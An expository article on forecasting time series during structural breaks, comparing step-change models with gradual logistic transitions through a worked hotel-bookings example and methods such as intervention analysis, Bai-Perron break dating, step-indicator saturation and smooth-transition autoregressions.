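# Forecasting through structural breaks: step changes and gradual logistic transitions

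## What a structural break is and why its shape matters to a forecaster

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates a time series, such as monthly sales or quarterly output. After a break, a model estimated on earlier data has the wrong parameters, and its forecasts can be far off. Much of the literature covers detecting breaks and dating them afterwards, but a forecaster also needs to know how a series moves from its old level to its new one.

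Suppose a hotel's monthly bookings are measured on a scale where the usual month is 100. Something changes after month 0, and two forecasters agree that bookings will settle at 120. The first expects bookings to be 120 from month 1 onward. The second expects them to rise slowly at first and then faster, with half of the increase complete by month 6. Their forecasts for month 24 are almost identical, but for month 4 the first forecasts 120 and the second about 105. That difference matters to the hotel because it has to decide how many people to employ.

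Month 0 is the forecast origin, the last date for which the forecasters have data. The horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the target date, so month 4 has a horizon of four. The adjustment period runs from the start of the shift until the series has settled at its new level. In this example, all of the disagreement falls within the adjustment period. Forecasters also tend to be forecasting during this period, because few see a break coming. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) say in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* that they have no clear-cut economic example of a break forecast in advance.

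### Two formulas for one shift

A level shift is a structural break in the mean around which a series moves. Write Δ for its size, here 20, and ℓ for the last period before the break, here month 0. The first forecaster has assumed a step change, a level shift that is complete within one period:

level = 100 + Δ·1(t after ℓ)

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The level is therefore 100 up to and including month 0, and 120 from month 1 on. The second forecaster has assumed a logistic transition:

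level = 100 + Δ·σ(κ(t − τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Δ is again the total change in the series, τ is the midpoint, when half of that change has happened, and κ sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the change takes about 4.4/κ periods. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, gives κ = 0.3 as an example of a slow transition and κ = 3 as one that resembles a step. With monthly data, these take roughly 15 months and 1.5 months. For the hotel's second forecaster, τ = 6 and κ = 0.5, so the same part of the transition takes about nine months.

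A very fast logistic transition is close to a step, but a step cannot approximate a slow one. The plain S-curve never reaches zero, so the hotel's curve is already about a point above 100 at month 0. Katz, who works on booking data at Airbnb, rescales the curve so that it is exactly zero up to ℓ, which moves the halfway point to slightly after τ.

Definitions in common use differ on whether a break has to be sudden. The statistics package Stata builds suddenness in: according to Stata's *Tests for structural breaks in time-series data*, a break occurs when a series "abruptly changes at a point in time". Katz allows changes that are "abrupt or gradual", and Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures, lists continuous breaks as a type of their own. The assumption can also sit unannounced in the algebra. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, start their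 review from this regression:

y_t = x_t′β + z_t′δ_j + u_t, for t = T_{j−1} + 1, …, T_j

Here y_t is the series, x_t and z_t are explanatory variables and u_t is the error. The coefficients β stay fixed throughout, while δ_j takes a new value after each break date T_j. Structural change is pure if every coefficient changes and partial if only some do. The equation doesn't allow δ to change gradually, so anyone who estimates it has assumed a step in the coefficients.

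### Outliers, trends and variances

A structural break is a lasting change, so a single odd month does not count as one. Chen and Liu (1993) observe in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* that regulations, policy changes and disasters produce both isolated odd values and lasting changes, and that both are frequent in time series. Software distinguishes the two by the pattern of a regressor. In SAS's *ARIMA Procedure*, a one-off outlier is represented by a variable equal to 1 at one date and 0 at all others, and a permanent level shift by a variable equal to 0 before that date and 1 from then on. A transitory change falls between the two, and JDemetra+'s *User-defined outliers*, a guide to seasonal-adjustment software, defines it as a run of outliers whose effect on the level fades.

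The patterns look the same at the forecast origin, although they look quite different once a few years of later data are available. If the hotel's latest month comes in at 120, next month's level could be 100, 120 or something in between, depending on which pattern has begun. According to IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, the manual of a numerical library, Chen and Liu's algorithm cannot classify an outlier that falls on the last observation. A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because the data needed to tell the patterns apart are not yet available.

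A change of trend alters the slope of a series, with or without a jump. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026), a study of New Zealand's electric-car subsidy, separates the two by fitting one straight line before each breakpoint and another after it. The level shift is the gap between the lines at the breakpoint:

level shift = (β₂ + γ₂·t\*) − (β₁ + γ₁·t\*)

where β₁ and β₂ are the intercepts of the two lines, γ₁ and γ₂ their slopes, and t\* the date of the break. The study calls its level shifts descriptive rather than causal, because it estimates the breakpoints from the same data and other events may have coincided with them.

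Another problem for a forecaster is that this method measures only the immediate change. A straight line through the first twelve months of the hotel's slow path climbs about 1.8 points a month and shows no upward jump at month 0. An analyst would report a new growth trend, and a forecast that extended it would rise past 120.

A change of variance alters the scatter of a series around its level, but not the level itself. Hansen points out that such a break need not affect point forecasts, but does affect intervals. In his equation for US GDP, the error variance is 14.8 before 1983 and 4.9 after, which makes the typical error about 40% smaller. A forecaster who ignored the change would have made much the same point forecast but drawn the interval around it far too wide.

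### A sudden change that looks gradual

In many series a high month tends to follow a high month, and an autoregression models this tendency. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, write the simplest version as y_t = γ + ρ·y_{t−1} + ε_t. This month's value is a constant γ, plus a fraction ρ of last month's value, plus a random shock ε_t. If γ is 20, ρ is 0.8 and last month's value was 100, the expected value this month is 20 + 80 = 100. So 100 is the equilibrium mean, the level to which the series returns without new shocks. In general, the equilibrium mean is γ/(1 − ρ). If a shock lifts the series to 110, the forecasts for the next three months are 108, 106.4 and 105.1, because the gap to the mean is multiplied by ρ each month.

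If the constant jumps from 20 to 24 after month 0, the equilibrium mean moves at once from 100 to 120. The series adjusts gradually. Its expected values over the next four months are 104, 107.2, 109.8 and 111.8, and it is still below 120 a year later. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry simulate this kind of case, with the same ρ and a mean that moves from 0 to 20, and get the same increments. So a slow rise on a chart does not prove that the underlying change was slow.

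| Months after the break | Step in the level | Logistic transition (τ = 6, κ = 0.5) | Step in the constant of an autoregression (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 101.5 | 104.0 |
| 2 | 120 | 102.4 | 107.2 |
| 4 | 120 | 105.4 | 111.8 |
| 6 | 120 | 110.0 | 114.8 |
| 9 | 120 | 116.4 | 117.3 |
| 12 | 120 | 119.1 | 118.6 |
| 24 | 120 | 120.0 | 119.9 |

The autoregressive path moves fastest at the start and then slows, whereas the logistic path starts slowly. Yet the two differ by only a few points in the first few months, when the forecaster most needs to tell them apart. Castle, Doornik and Hendry also distinguish direct shifts, caused by a change in the constant, from induced shifts, caused by a change in ρ. Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.833 with the constant still at 20 also takes the equilibrium mean to 120, but the series approaches it more slowly than after a change in the constant.

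Suppose the forecaster doesn't notice the shift and keeps the old equation. After a month at 107.2, the equation forecasts a fall to 105.8, but the series rises to 109.8. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, finds that forecasts generally tend to move in the opposite direction to the data after the equilibrium shifts. In this example, each one-month forecast is 4 points too low. If the series itself had jumped to 120 in month 1, the error would have been 20 in that month and 4 in each month after. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) derives this pattern, in which the first expected error equals the whole shift and each later one is a constant fraction of it. Errors that keep the same sign do not average out, which is why Castle, Fawcett and Hendry regard unmodelled level shifts as the worst source of systematic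 forecast failure.

### How to score a forecast

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. (Some forecasters subtract the outcome from the forecast, as the textbook chapter *Error measures* does, which reverses the sign.) Forecasters usually summarize the errors with the root mean square forecast error (RMSFE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring makes large errors count for more than small ones.

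If the hotel's bookings follow the slow path exactly, the forecaster who predicted 120 every month has an RMSFE of 11.2 over the first year. If they jump, the forecaster who expected the slow path also has an RMSFE of 11.2, so neither assumption is safer by this measure. But RMSFE ignores the sign of the errors, which average −9.2 in the first case and +9.2 in the second. The sign matters to a hotel because having too many staff is a different problem from having too few.

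Many forecasts are given as an interval with a stated probability, say 80%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and it should be close to the stated probability. Lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven language models for 90% intervals on a thousand numerical questions, and the best model's intervals contained 79.1% of the answers. They also point out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. Intervals should therefore be judged on width as well as coverage.

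Breaks can also make overall interval coverage misleading. If 80% intervals fail in all six months of an adjustment period but work as intended in the other 94 months of a 100-month sample, overall coverage is still about 75%. That shortfall looks mild, even though the intervals failed throughout the only period when people were worried.

The log score measures the quality of the whole forecast distribution. It is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome y, and lower is better. Suppose the outcome for month 4 is 105.4. A normal forecast distribution centred on 105.4 with a standard deviation of 5 scores 2.5, and one centred on 120 with the same standard deviation scores 6.8. If the forecaster who expects 120 were less certain and used a standard deviation of 15, the score would be 4.1.

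The log score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that forecasters compare two methods by their average scores over the same outcomes. They warn that part of the literature reverses the sign, so that higher is better, and that different proper scores can rank two imperfect methods differently even with unlimited data. Every method is imperfect during a level shift, so the choice of score can determine which one appears better.

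### What a forecaster has to find out

Someone forecasting during a level shift has to predict how the series will move while it adjusts, what level it will reach, and whether it will return to its old level.

The hotel's two forecasters disagreed only about the path of adjustment because they had already agreed on a final level of 120. In practice, forecasters have to estimate Δ from the data, so the assumed shape also affects the forecast of the final level. Suppose bookings follow the slow path and the forecast origin is month 4. A step model averages the four months since the break, estimates a new level of about 103, and forecasts 103 for every later month. A logistic model can forecast further growth, but it has to estimate the final level from only the early part of the S-curve. A curve with Δ = 40 and τ = 7.4 stays within one point of the hotel's curve through month 4 but levels off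 at 140 instead of 120.

The step and logistic formulas are both monotone, meaning they move in only one direction, so neither fits a series that jumps to 120 and then slides back to 108. Katz recommends the logistic form only for breaks that persist and move in roughly one direction. But the 2020 pandemic, the main test of these models, also produced breaks that partly reversed.

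## Models that treat the break as a step

Most models of a sudden break contain a step indicator, a regressor that takes one value before a given date and another after it. Although the indicator changes abruptly, the forecast may change gradually, depending on where the indicator enters the equation and on the model's assumptions about later breaks.

### A step at a known date

Suppose the hotel opened a new wing at the end of month 0. An analyst who knows this can write bookings as

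y_t = μ + Δ·S_t + N_t

where S_t is 0 up to month 0 and 1 afterwards, and N_t is everything else that moves the series. If N_t is pure noise, the least-squares estimate of μ is the average before the break, and the estimate of μ + Δ is the average after it. The forecast for every later month is that second average. After one month it rests on a single observation, so if monthly noise has a standard deviation of 5, the error in the estimated level does too. It takes four months of data to halve that error and sixteen to halve it again.

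Box and Tiao (1975) developed intervention analysis, which lets an effect build up or fade, and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index. They modeled both the noise and the intervention's effect with difference equations, which link each value to earlier ones. SAS's program for the smog example, *An Intervention Model for Ozone Data*, includes a step that begins in 1960 and separate interventions for the summer and winter months.

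Hibbs (1974), in *On Analyzing the Effects of Policy Interventions*, describes the procedure from an earlier report by the same two statisticians. The analyst fits a model of N_t to the data from before the intervention, adds an equation for the effect, and then estimates everything together. The simplest equation for a gradual effect is

effect_t = δ·effect_{t−1} + ω·S_t

Here ω is the effect in the first month, and δ is the fraction of last month's effect that carries over. If δ is 0, the whole effect arrives at once. If ω is 4 and δ is 0.8, the effect is 4, 7.2, 9.8 and 11.8 in the first four months, and it approaches ω/(1 − δ) = 20. The approach is geometric, so the remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each month, in this case a fifth. An analyst who expects a temporary effect replaces the step with a pulse, which equals 1 only in month 1. The effect is then 4 in month 1, 3.2 in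 month 2 and 2.6 in month 3, and it continues to shrink toward zero.

So the forecast is flat after an immediate step, still rising after a geometric one, and returning to the old level after a pulse. The estimate of δ strongly affects the final level. Raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the effect in month 2 only from 7.2 to 7.6, but doubles the final effect from 20 to 40. If δ is 1, the effect grows by ω every month and never levels off. Hibbs suggests using δ = 1 for series that converge so slowly that the new level lies far beyond the data.

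Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021) write in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* that analysts should ideally choose the shape of the break in advance. In January 2014 the Australian government stopped doctors from adding refills to new prescriptions for low-dose quetiapine, an antipsychotic. Schaffer and colleagues expected an immediate drop and then a further decline, so they included both a step and a ramp, a regressor that grows by one each month. They estimated that monthly dispensings fell by 3,285 immediately and by a further 1,397 each month.

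By December the two effects add up to about 20,000 fewer dispensings a month. Another year of the same ramp would bring the reduction to almost 37,000 a month, and the model sets no limit on the decline. The researchers limit their findings to the study period, which ended that December.

A known date can also be the wrong place for the step. Schaffer and colleagues note that after Australia announced tighter rules for alprazolam, an anxiety drug, prescribing began to fall before the rules took effect. A step placed at the official date would count part of that fall as belonging to the old level.

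### Outlier types in official statistics

Software for official seasonal adjustment offers a fixed set of such regressors. The U.S. Census Bureau defines them in the manual for its program X-13ARIMA-SEATS. The table shows four of them applied to a hotel whose bookings were steady at 100 and then rose to 120 in month 1. In this example, the rest of the series is pure noise and each regressor explains the whole jump.

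| Outlier type | Regressor, for an event at date t₀ | Forecasts for months 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 1 at t₀, otherwise 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Temporary change (α = 0.7) | 0 before t₀, then α^(t − t₀) | 114, 109.8, 106.9 |
| Level shift | −1 before t₀, then 0 | 120, 120, 120 |
| Ramp from month 0 to month 4 | rises by 1 a month up to month 4, then stays at 0 | 140, 160, 180 |

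One observation thus supports forecasts for month 4 that range from 100 to 180. JDemetra+'s *Linearisation with the TRAMO and RegARIMA models* shows that the first three types can all be written as a pulse passed through the equation for a gradual effect, with δ equal to 0 for an additive outlier, 1 for a level shift and a value between 0 and 1 for a temporary change. By choosing one of these types, a forecaster therefore assumes how much of the latest surprise will last.

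The level shift is coded as −1 before the break and 0 afterward. Coding it as 0 and then 1 would fit the data equally well, but the U.S. Census Bureau explains that using −1 and then 0 keeps the regression part of the forecast at the most recent level of the series. Because the variable is 0 at all future dates, the constant in the regression is the current level, and the −1 moves the fitted values for earlier years down or up to their former level.

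X-13ARIMA-SEATS can also detect outliers automatically. At each date it calculates t-statistics for an additive outlier, a level shift and a temporary change, and it adds the significant ones to the model. Ten years of monthly data give nearly 360 candidates. The program does not search for ramps, so unless an analyst specifies one, it can describe a gradual change only as a combination of abrupt ones.

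An analyst can do better by hand. According to the manual, a short sequence of these variables often approximates a more complex response reasonably well, though it adds a parameter or two. The available variables include quadratic ramps, and an accelerating ramp followed by a decelerating one would trace a rough S-curve. But a ramp needs an end date, which is still in the future during the adjustment period.

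### Steps at unknown dates

Often nobody knows when the level shifted, or how many times. One solution is to try every possible set of break dates, fit a separate mean or regression to each segment, and keep the set with the smallest sum of squared residuals. With five breaks in 120 months, there are about 183 million sets to try.

Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, made the search practical. A segment is defined by its start and end dates, so 120 months contain only 7,260 possible segments, however many breaks there are. The algorithm calculates the squared residuals for each segment once. It then finds the best single break for every shorter stretch of the data, adds one more segment to those solutions to find the best pair of breaks, and continues in the same way. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the same answer as the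 full search.

The forecast after the last break uses the coefficients of the final segment. In a model of the mean alone, the forecast is the average of the observations since that break. If some coefficients stay fixed throughout, forecasters can still estimate those from the whole sample, and Casini and Perron note that this makes the estimates more precise.

They also report that as the sample grows, the estimate of a break's relative position, say 60% of the way through, converges on the true value. The estimate of the month does not converge, because only the observations near a break contain information about when it happened. Larger breaks are easier to date. In large samples, uncertainty about the dates does not affect the distribution of the other estimates, so an error of a month or two is tolerable when the last segment is long.

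The method requires every segment to contain a minimum share of the sample, which is a problem for forecasters because their last segment is usually short. In a sample of 120 months, even a 5% minimum is six months, so if the hotel's bookings jumped four months ago, the method cannot select the correct date. Casini and Perron do not regard the requirement as restrictive in practice, since the share can be small, and they are right where a historian is concerned.

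The search returns a break date even when the change was gradual. Suppose bookings stay at 100 for 24 months and then follow the first 24 months of the hotel's slow path, without noise. A search for one break starts the new level in month 6 of that path, when half of the increase has already happened. The forecast is the average from then on, 118.3, which is below 120 because the last segment includes part of the climb. A second break would improve the fit, even though bookings never jumped.

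Step-indicator saturation does not require a minimum segment length. Castle and colleagues start with a step indicator at almost every date and keep those that are statistically significant. The full set has about as many indicators as there are observations, too many for one regression, so their software enters them in blocks, selects within each block, and repeats the process with different blocks until it finds no more significant indicators.

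A strict significance level keeps accidental steps rare. At 0.1%, a series of 120 months should produce about 0.12 false steps on average, although Castle and colleagues report that the method keeps false steps at somewhat more than the nominal rate in simulations. Each indicator is 1 up to its date and 0 afterwards, as in the Census Bureau's coding, so all of them are 0 over the forecast period and the forecast comes from the constant and the other remaining regressors. A temporary disturbance takes two steps, one up and one down. In a model of British wages since 1862, the method selected steps for 1920, 1922, 1939 and 1940, but these formed pairs that almost cancelled out, so the researchers replaced them with one-year dummies for 1922 and 1940.

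### Steps that may recur

All of these models forecast no further steps. A forecaster who expects steps to recur can model them as random events.

In a Markov-switching model, the level moves among a few fixed values, and the chance of a move depends only on the current level. Suppose the hotel's level is always either 100 or 120 and has a 95% chance of staying where it is from one month to the next. If the level is now 120, the forecast h months ahead is 110 + 10·0.9^h, which gives 119 for next month and 112.8 for a year from now. As h grows, the forecast approaches 110, a level the hotel never has. The full forecast distribution has two peaks, near 100 and 120, which a single-number forecast doesn't show.

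The forecaster also has to infer which level currently applies. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and bookings are exactly 120 for three months after a long spell at 100. The probability that the level has switched is 28% after the first month, 76% after the second and 95% after the third. The estimated level therefore rises to 105.6, then 115.2, then 119.1, which looks gradual although the model allows only jumps.

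Regime-switching models suit a series that returns to earlier levels. Garcia and Perron (1996) applied one to inflation-adjusted interest rates in *An Analysis of the Real Interest Rate Under Regime Shifts*. But if the hotel's bookings settled at 140, a model with levels of 100 and 120 would have no regime for that level.

A random level shift model does not fix the levels in advance:

level_t = level_{t−1} + J_t·η_t

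In each period J_t is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and η_t is the random size of the shift. If the shifts average zero, the forecast is flat at the current estimated level, as it is after a single step, but the interval is wider because it allows for future shifts. If p is 2% a month and the shifts have a standard deviation of 20, there is a 78% chance of no shift in the coming year, but the possible shifts alone give the level a standard deviation of almost 10 by the end of the year.

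Future shifts in this model widen the interval but give the forecast no direction. In *Forecasting in the presence of in-sample and out-of-sample breaks*, Xu and Perron (2024) let the forecasting model's parameters shift in the same way, but make two changes to give the forecast a direction. They let the probability of a shift depend on other variables that can themselves be forecast, and they let the parameters tend back towards a mean, which assumes that part of a shift will reverse. They report substantial gains in accuracy in two applications.

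The stochastic permanent breaks model, or STOPBREAK, avoids separate regimes altogether. In its standard form, the forecast m_t is a running estimate of the level, which changes after each forecast error e_t:

m_{t+1} = m_t + q_t·e_t, where q_t = e_t²/(γ + e_t²)

The weight q_t is close to 0 after a small error and close to 1 after a large one, so most noise barely changes the forecast, but a jump moves it most of the way to the new level. With γ at 100, an error of 5 raises the forecast by 1, and an error of 20 raises it by 16. The forecast made at any given date is the same for all later dates.

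A fixed-mean model has a weight of 0, and a random walk, which forecasts that the latest value will continue, has a weight of 1. *Forecasting in the presence of level shifts* (Smith, 2005) compared these approaches on US inflation. Fixed-mean models gave substantially biased forecasts, while the random walk was unbiased but imprecise in periods without shifts. STOPBREAK forecast better than several alternatives.

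The formula handles slow changes poorly because it mostly discards the small errors they produce. On the hotel's slow path, with γ still at 100, bookings reach 110 in month 6 and 112.4 in month 7, but the forecast for month 7 is only 105.3.

### Why an abrupt change can produce a gradual one

In the hotel's autoregression, a sudden rise in the constant moved bookings only gradually towards 120. The general formula takes two lines. Without the random shocks, the equation is y_t = c + ρ·y_{t−1}. Write μ for the old equilibrium mean and μ′ for the new one. Since μ′ = c′ + ρ·μ′, where c′ is the new constant, subtracting this from the equation gives

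y_t − μ′ = ρ·(y_{t−1} − μ′)

The gap to the new mean shrinks by the factor ρ every period. Starting from the old mean, the level k periods after the change is therefore

y_k = μ′ − ρ^k·(μ′ − μ)

With ρ at 0.8, half of the gap closes in about 3.1 months and 90% in just over ten. Intervention analysis uses the same geometric curve, with δ in place of ρ.

For the hotel, the monthly gains on the geometric curve shrink from the start (4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2.0), whereas on the S-curve they grow from 0.9 between months 1 and 2 to about 2.4 around month 6 before they shrink. Without noise, the first two gains would be enough to tell the curves apart, because the second is smaller than the first only on the geometric curve.

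The geometric curve also lets the forecaster estimate the final level early. If the forecaster knows from older data that ρ is 0.8, a first gain of 4 implies a total gain of 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. But this calculation multiplies noise by five as well, so a first month that is 2 points too high raises the implied final level by 10.

An autoregression with more than one lag can also respond slowly at first to a step change. Castle and colleagues estimate an equation for British unemployment with coefficients of 1.24 on last year's rate and −0.35 on the rate the year before that. If the constant in that equation rises by 1, unemployment rises by 1 in the first year, 1.24 in the second and 1.19 in the third. The path is mildly S-shaped even though the constant changed in a single step.

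Where an analyst puts a step indicator therefore matters as much as its date. If it enters the level, as in the equation for the hotel's new wing, bookings jump by Δ and the forecast is flat apart from what the noise model adds. If it enters an equation that contains last month's bookings, bookings approach their new mean geometrically and the forecast keeps rising. In that equation, the rate of approach must equal the rate at which bookings normally recover from shocks. Intervention analysis can estimate the two rates separately.

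### Direct and induced shifts

One equation covers both direct shifts, which change the constant, and induced shifts, which change ρ. With S_t again equal to 0 before the break and 1 after it, the equation is

y_t = c + ρ·y_{t−1} + a·S_t + b·S_t·y_{t−1} + ε_t

In a direct shift only a differs from zero, and in an induced shift only b does. For the hotel's shift from 100 to 120, a is 4 if the shift is direct, and b is 0.033 if it is induced. But last month's bookings stay between 100 and 120 throughout the adjustment, so the term b·y_{t−1} stays between 3.3 and 4. Because this term is almost constant, a plain step indicator fits an induced shift nearly as well. A significant step indicator can therefore mean either kind of shift.

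The confusion does little harm to the fit but can damage the forecast. If ρ has changed and the model includes only a step, the estimate of ρ falls between the old value and the new one, and the forecasts approach the wrong mean at the wrong speed.

Castle and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They first find the steps by saturation, then multiply each one by the lagged value of the series and use the data to select between the plain steps and the products. In 1974, Hibbs had described regressions with the same kind of product for interventions at known dates. In simulated series of 45 observations, step indicators alone gave good one-step forecasts after direct shifts but were usually the worst method after induced ones. The two-stage version was reliable in both cases and lost little accuracy when the shift was direct.

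Results on real data are mixed. For British unemployment, Castle and colleagues estimated equations on data up to 2009 and tested the forecasts on later years. The RMSFE was 0.67 percentage points without step indicators and 0.65 with seven of them. It fell to 0.40 when they multiplied the 1974 step indicator by lagged unemployment and used the product in place of the original indicator. The 1974 break came decades before the forecast origin, but modelling it this way altered the estimate of how unemployment moves from year to year.

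Step indicators improved the fit of a wage inflation model but made its forecasts worse. They cut the typical error within the sample from 3.8 to 2.6 percentage points, while the RMSFE for 2010 to 2018 rose from 1.89 to 3.36, and the forecasts were well above the outcomes. Using products of the step indicators with lagged inflation lowered the RMSFE to 2.59, which was still worse than leaving the breaks out. A simple autoregression had an RMSFE of 1.68. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that their wage equation is badly misspecified, so the steps may have been compensating for other faults in it. They also found that step indicators described UK GDP well during the pandemic lockdowns but forecast it badly.

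## Models that treat the break as a logistic transition

A step model describes a shift only by its date and size. A logistic model adds a speed, so it can forecast the rest of a change that is still under way. The accuracy of that forecast depends mostly on how much of the curve the data already cover.

### What the speed parameter does

For the hotel, the model is

y_t = 100 + Δ·σ(κ(t − τ)) + noise

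with Δ = 20, τ = 6 and κ = 0.5. The transition is 90% complete when κ(t − τ) equals ln 9, or about 2.2, and 10% complete when it equals −2.2. The time between the two points is therefore 2·ln 9/κ, which is where the figure of 4.4/κ periods comes from.

The same formula can describe anything from a sudden jump to a steady trend. As κ grows, the curve approaches a step at τ. When κ is small, the middle of the curve is nearly a straight line with slope Δκ/4.

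The curve also implies a mechanism. If G is the share of the change that has happened so far, then

dG/dt = κ·G·(1 − G)

Growth is slow at first because G is small, and slow at the end because 1 − G is small. A logistic curve therefore suits changes that spread from person to person. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, argues that a forecaster should have good reasons to expect one, ideally that something is multiplying while competing for a limited resource. A hotel that gains guests through recommendations from earlier guests might qualify, but one that has opened a new wing would not. Modis also accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve, but a forecaster in the adjustment period hasn't observed a large section yet.

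### Transitions driven by time

In the simplest logistic models, the date alone determines how far the change has gone. Lin and Teräsvirta (1994), in *Testing the Constancy of Regression Parameters Against Continuous Structural Change*, replaced the usual assumption of a single break with parameters that change continuously. The regression becomes

y_t = x_t′β + G(t)·x_t′δ + u_t

where G(t) is the logistic function. The coefficients are β before the transition and β + δ after it, and during the transition they lie in between.

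*Unit roots and smooth transitions* (Leybourne, Newbold and Vougas, 1998) applied the idea to a common test of whether a series is integrated, meaning that it becomes stationary only after differencing. The alternative hypothesis is that the series fluctuates around a mean or trend. Other researchers had allowed an abrupt break in that trend, which the paper replaced with a smooth transition from one trend to another. If the hotel's bookings are a random walk, the simplest integrated series, the best forecast is the latest value, but if they are partway through a transition, the forecast should continue along the curve.

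As with a step indicator, the position of the logistic function in the equation affects how quickly bookings respond. Suppose the constant in the hotel's autoregression rises from 20 to 24 along the S-curve, with ρ = 0.8 and bookings at 100 in month 0. The equilibrium mean passes 110 in month 6, but bookings pass 110 only in month 10, when the equilibrium mean is already 117.6. If the logistic function describes the mean itself, bookings follow the curve without this delay.

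González, Hubrich and Teräsvirta (2009), in *Forecasting inflation with gradual regime shifts and exogenous information*, write their model in both ways. They call it a shifting-mean autoregression. Its mean or constant is a sum of logistic functions,

δ₀ + δ₁·G₁(t) + δ₂·G₂(t) + …

each with its own size, midpoint and speed. A single logistic function can only rise or fall, but a sum of them can do both. González and Teräsvirta, in *Modelling Autoregressive Processes with a Shifting Mean*, introduced the model and compared it on two series with abrupt breaks chosen by Bai and Perron's approach.

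González and colleagues avoid estimating every parameter at once by setting up 10,000 candidate curves, one for each combination of 100 speeds and 100 midpoints. Their procedure finds the curve most strongly correlated with the current model's residuals and uses a test by Lin and Teräsvirta to decide whether to add it. If the curve is added, an ordinary regression re-estimates the sizes of all the transitions, and the search starts again. The search stops when a curve fails the test or the model has ten transitions.

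Inflation in the euro area, the UK and the US needed four transitions each. The euro area's mean starts at 10.55%, falls by 8.59 and 2.29 points in two transitions, rises by 1.71 and 0.85 points in the other two, and ends at 2.23%. Inflation was rising again when the data ended in May 2008, but the fitted mean did not rise with it because there was too little information about what kind of shift had begun.

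All four transitions were essentially over by then, so without outside information the model would forecast 2.23% for every later month. A time-driven logistic model forecasts further change only if the analyst has found a transition that is still incomplete; otherwise its forecast is flat, like that of a step model.

### Transitions driven by the series itself

A smooth-transition autoregression (STAR) uses the same S-shaped function in a different way. The function usually depends on a past value of the series, although it can also depend on another variable. Van Dijk, Teräsvirta and Franses (2002) survey these models in *Smooth Transition Autoregressive Models*. A simple version for the hotel is

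y_t = 20 + 4·σ(y_{t−1} − 110) + 0.8·y_{t−1} + ε_t

The constant is 20 and the equilibrium mean is 100 when last month's bookings were well below 110, rising to 24 and 120 when they were well above it. If a shock lifts bookings from 100 to 108 and no other shocks follow, bookings fall to 106.9 and 105.7 over the next two months and eventually return to 100. If the shock lifts them to 115 instead, they rise to 116.0 and 116.8 and continue towards 120.

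Here the S-curve describes how the equation changes with the level of bookings, not how bookings change over time. A bad enough month could later push bookings back below 110 and towards 100, whereas a single time-driven transition never reverses. So a STAR model, like a Markov-switching model, suits a series that returns to earlier levels, while a time-driven model suits a lasting shift to a new level.

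Once a forecaster has estimated a time-driven curve, its value is known for every future date. But in a STAR model, the curve's value depends on future bookings, which are uncertain, so forecasts beyond the next month usually require simulation. About half of the simulated paths starting at exactly 110 would end up near 100 and half near 120.

### Ramps and exponential approaches

Analysts can also model a gradual shift with a ramp or an exponential approach to the new level, which is the continuous version of the geometric curve in intervention analysis. The table shows the gain in the hotel's bookings under each shape if the total gain is 20 and half of it has happened by month 6.

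| Month | Ramp over 12 months | Exponential approach | Logistic (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| 24 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 20.0 |

The shapes are never more than 2.3 points apart in the first six months, but they imply different growth afterwards. In month 7 the logistic curve adds 2.4 points, the ramp 1.7 and the exponential approach 1.1.

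A ramp with no end date is a change of trend. *nlive* (Capuano and Wagner, 2023) describes a software package for studying cognitive decline in old age, which fits an S-shaped curve, two straight lines that meet at a sharp bend, or two straight lines joined by a short smooth curve. Only the S-shaped curve levels off. Capuano and Wagner warn that an older formula for the smooth join can create an artificial rise just after the bend, where a forecaster would look for the first signs of a new direction.

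The word "exponential" has another meaning in this literature. Boutahar (2018), in *Testing for change in mean of heteroskedastic time series*, lists the function 1 − exp(−γ(x − τ)²) as a common alternative to the logistic, with x as the date. This function falls to zero at τ and then rises again, so it describes a temporary disturbance. In regime models, where x is often a past value of the series, the logistic function turns into an abrupt threshold as the speed γ grows, but the exponential one does not. According to EViews' *User's Guide*, a model with the exponential function becomes linear as γ approaches either zero or infinity.

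### Fitting the curve

For any given τ and κ, ordinary regression on the values of the logistic function gives the starting level and Δ. Nonlinear least squares searches for the τ and κ that minimise the sum of squared residuals. An analyst can try a grid of values or start from a guess and improve it step by step. The second method is faster but can stop at a local minimum that isn't the best fit overall.

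The starting guess therefore matters, and software often supplies it. The function described in TIBCO's *Fitting a Logistic Curve* calculates starting values for the ceiling, the midpoint and a scale parameter equal to 1/κ. It assumes that the curve starts from zero, so an analyst would first subtract 100 from the hotel's bookings. Capuano and Wagner's program sets its starting values for the two levels from the beginning and end of the time range. This is sensible for a completed transition, but in month 4 of an unfinished one, it would use the current level as the starting value for the final level.

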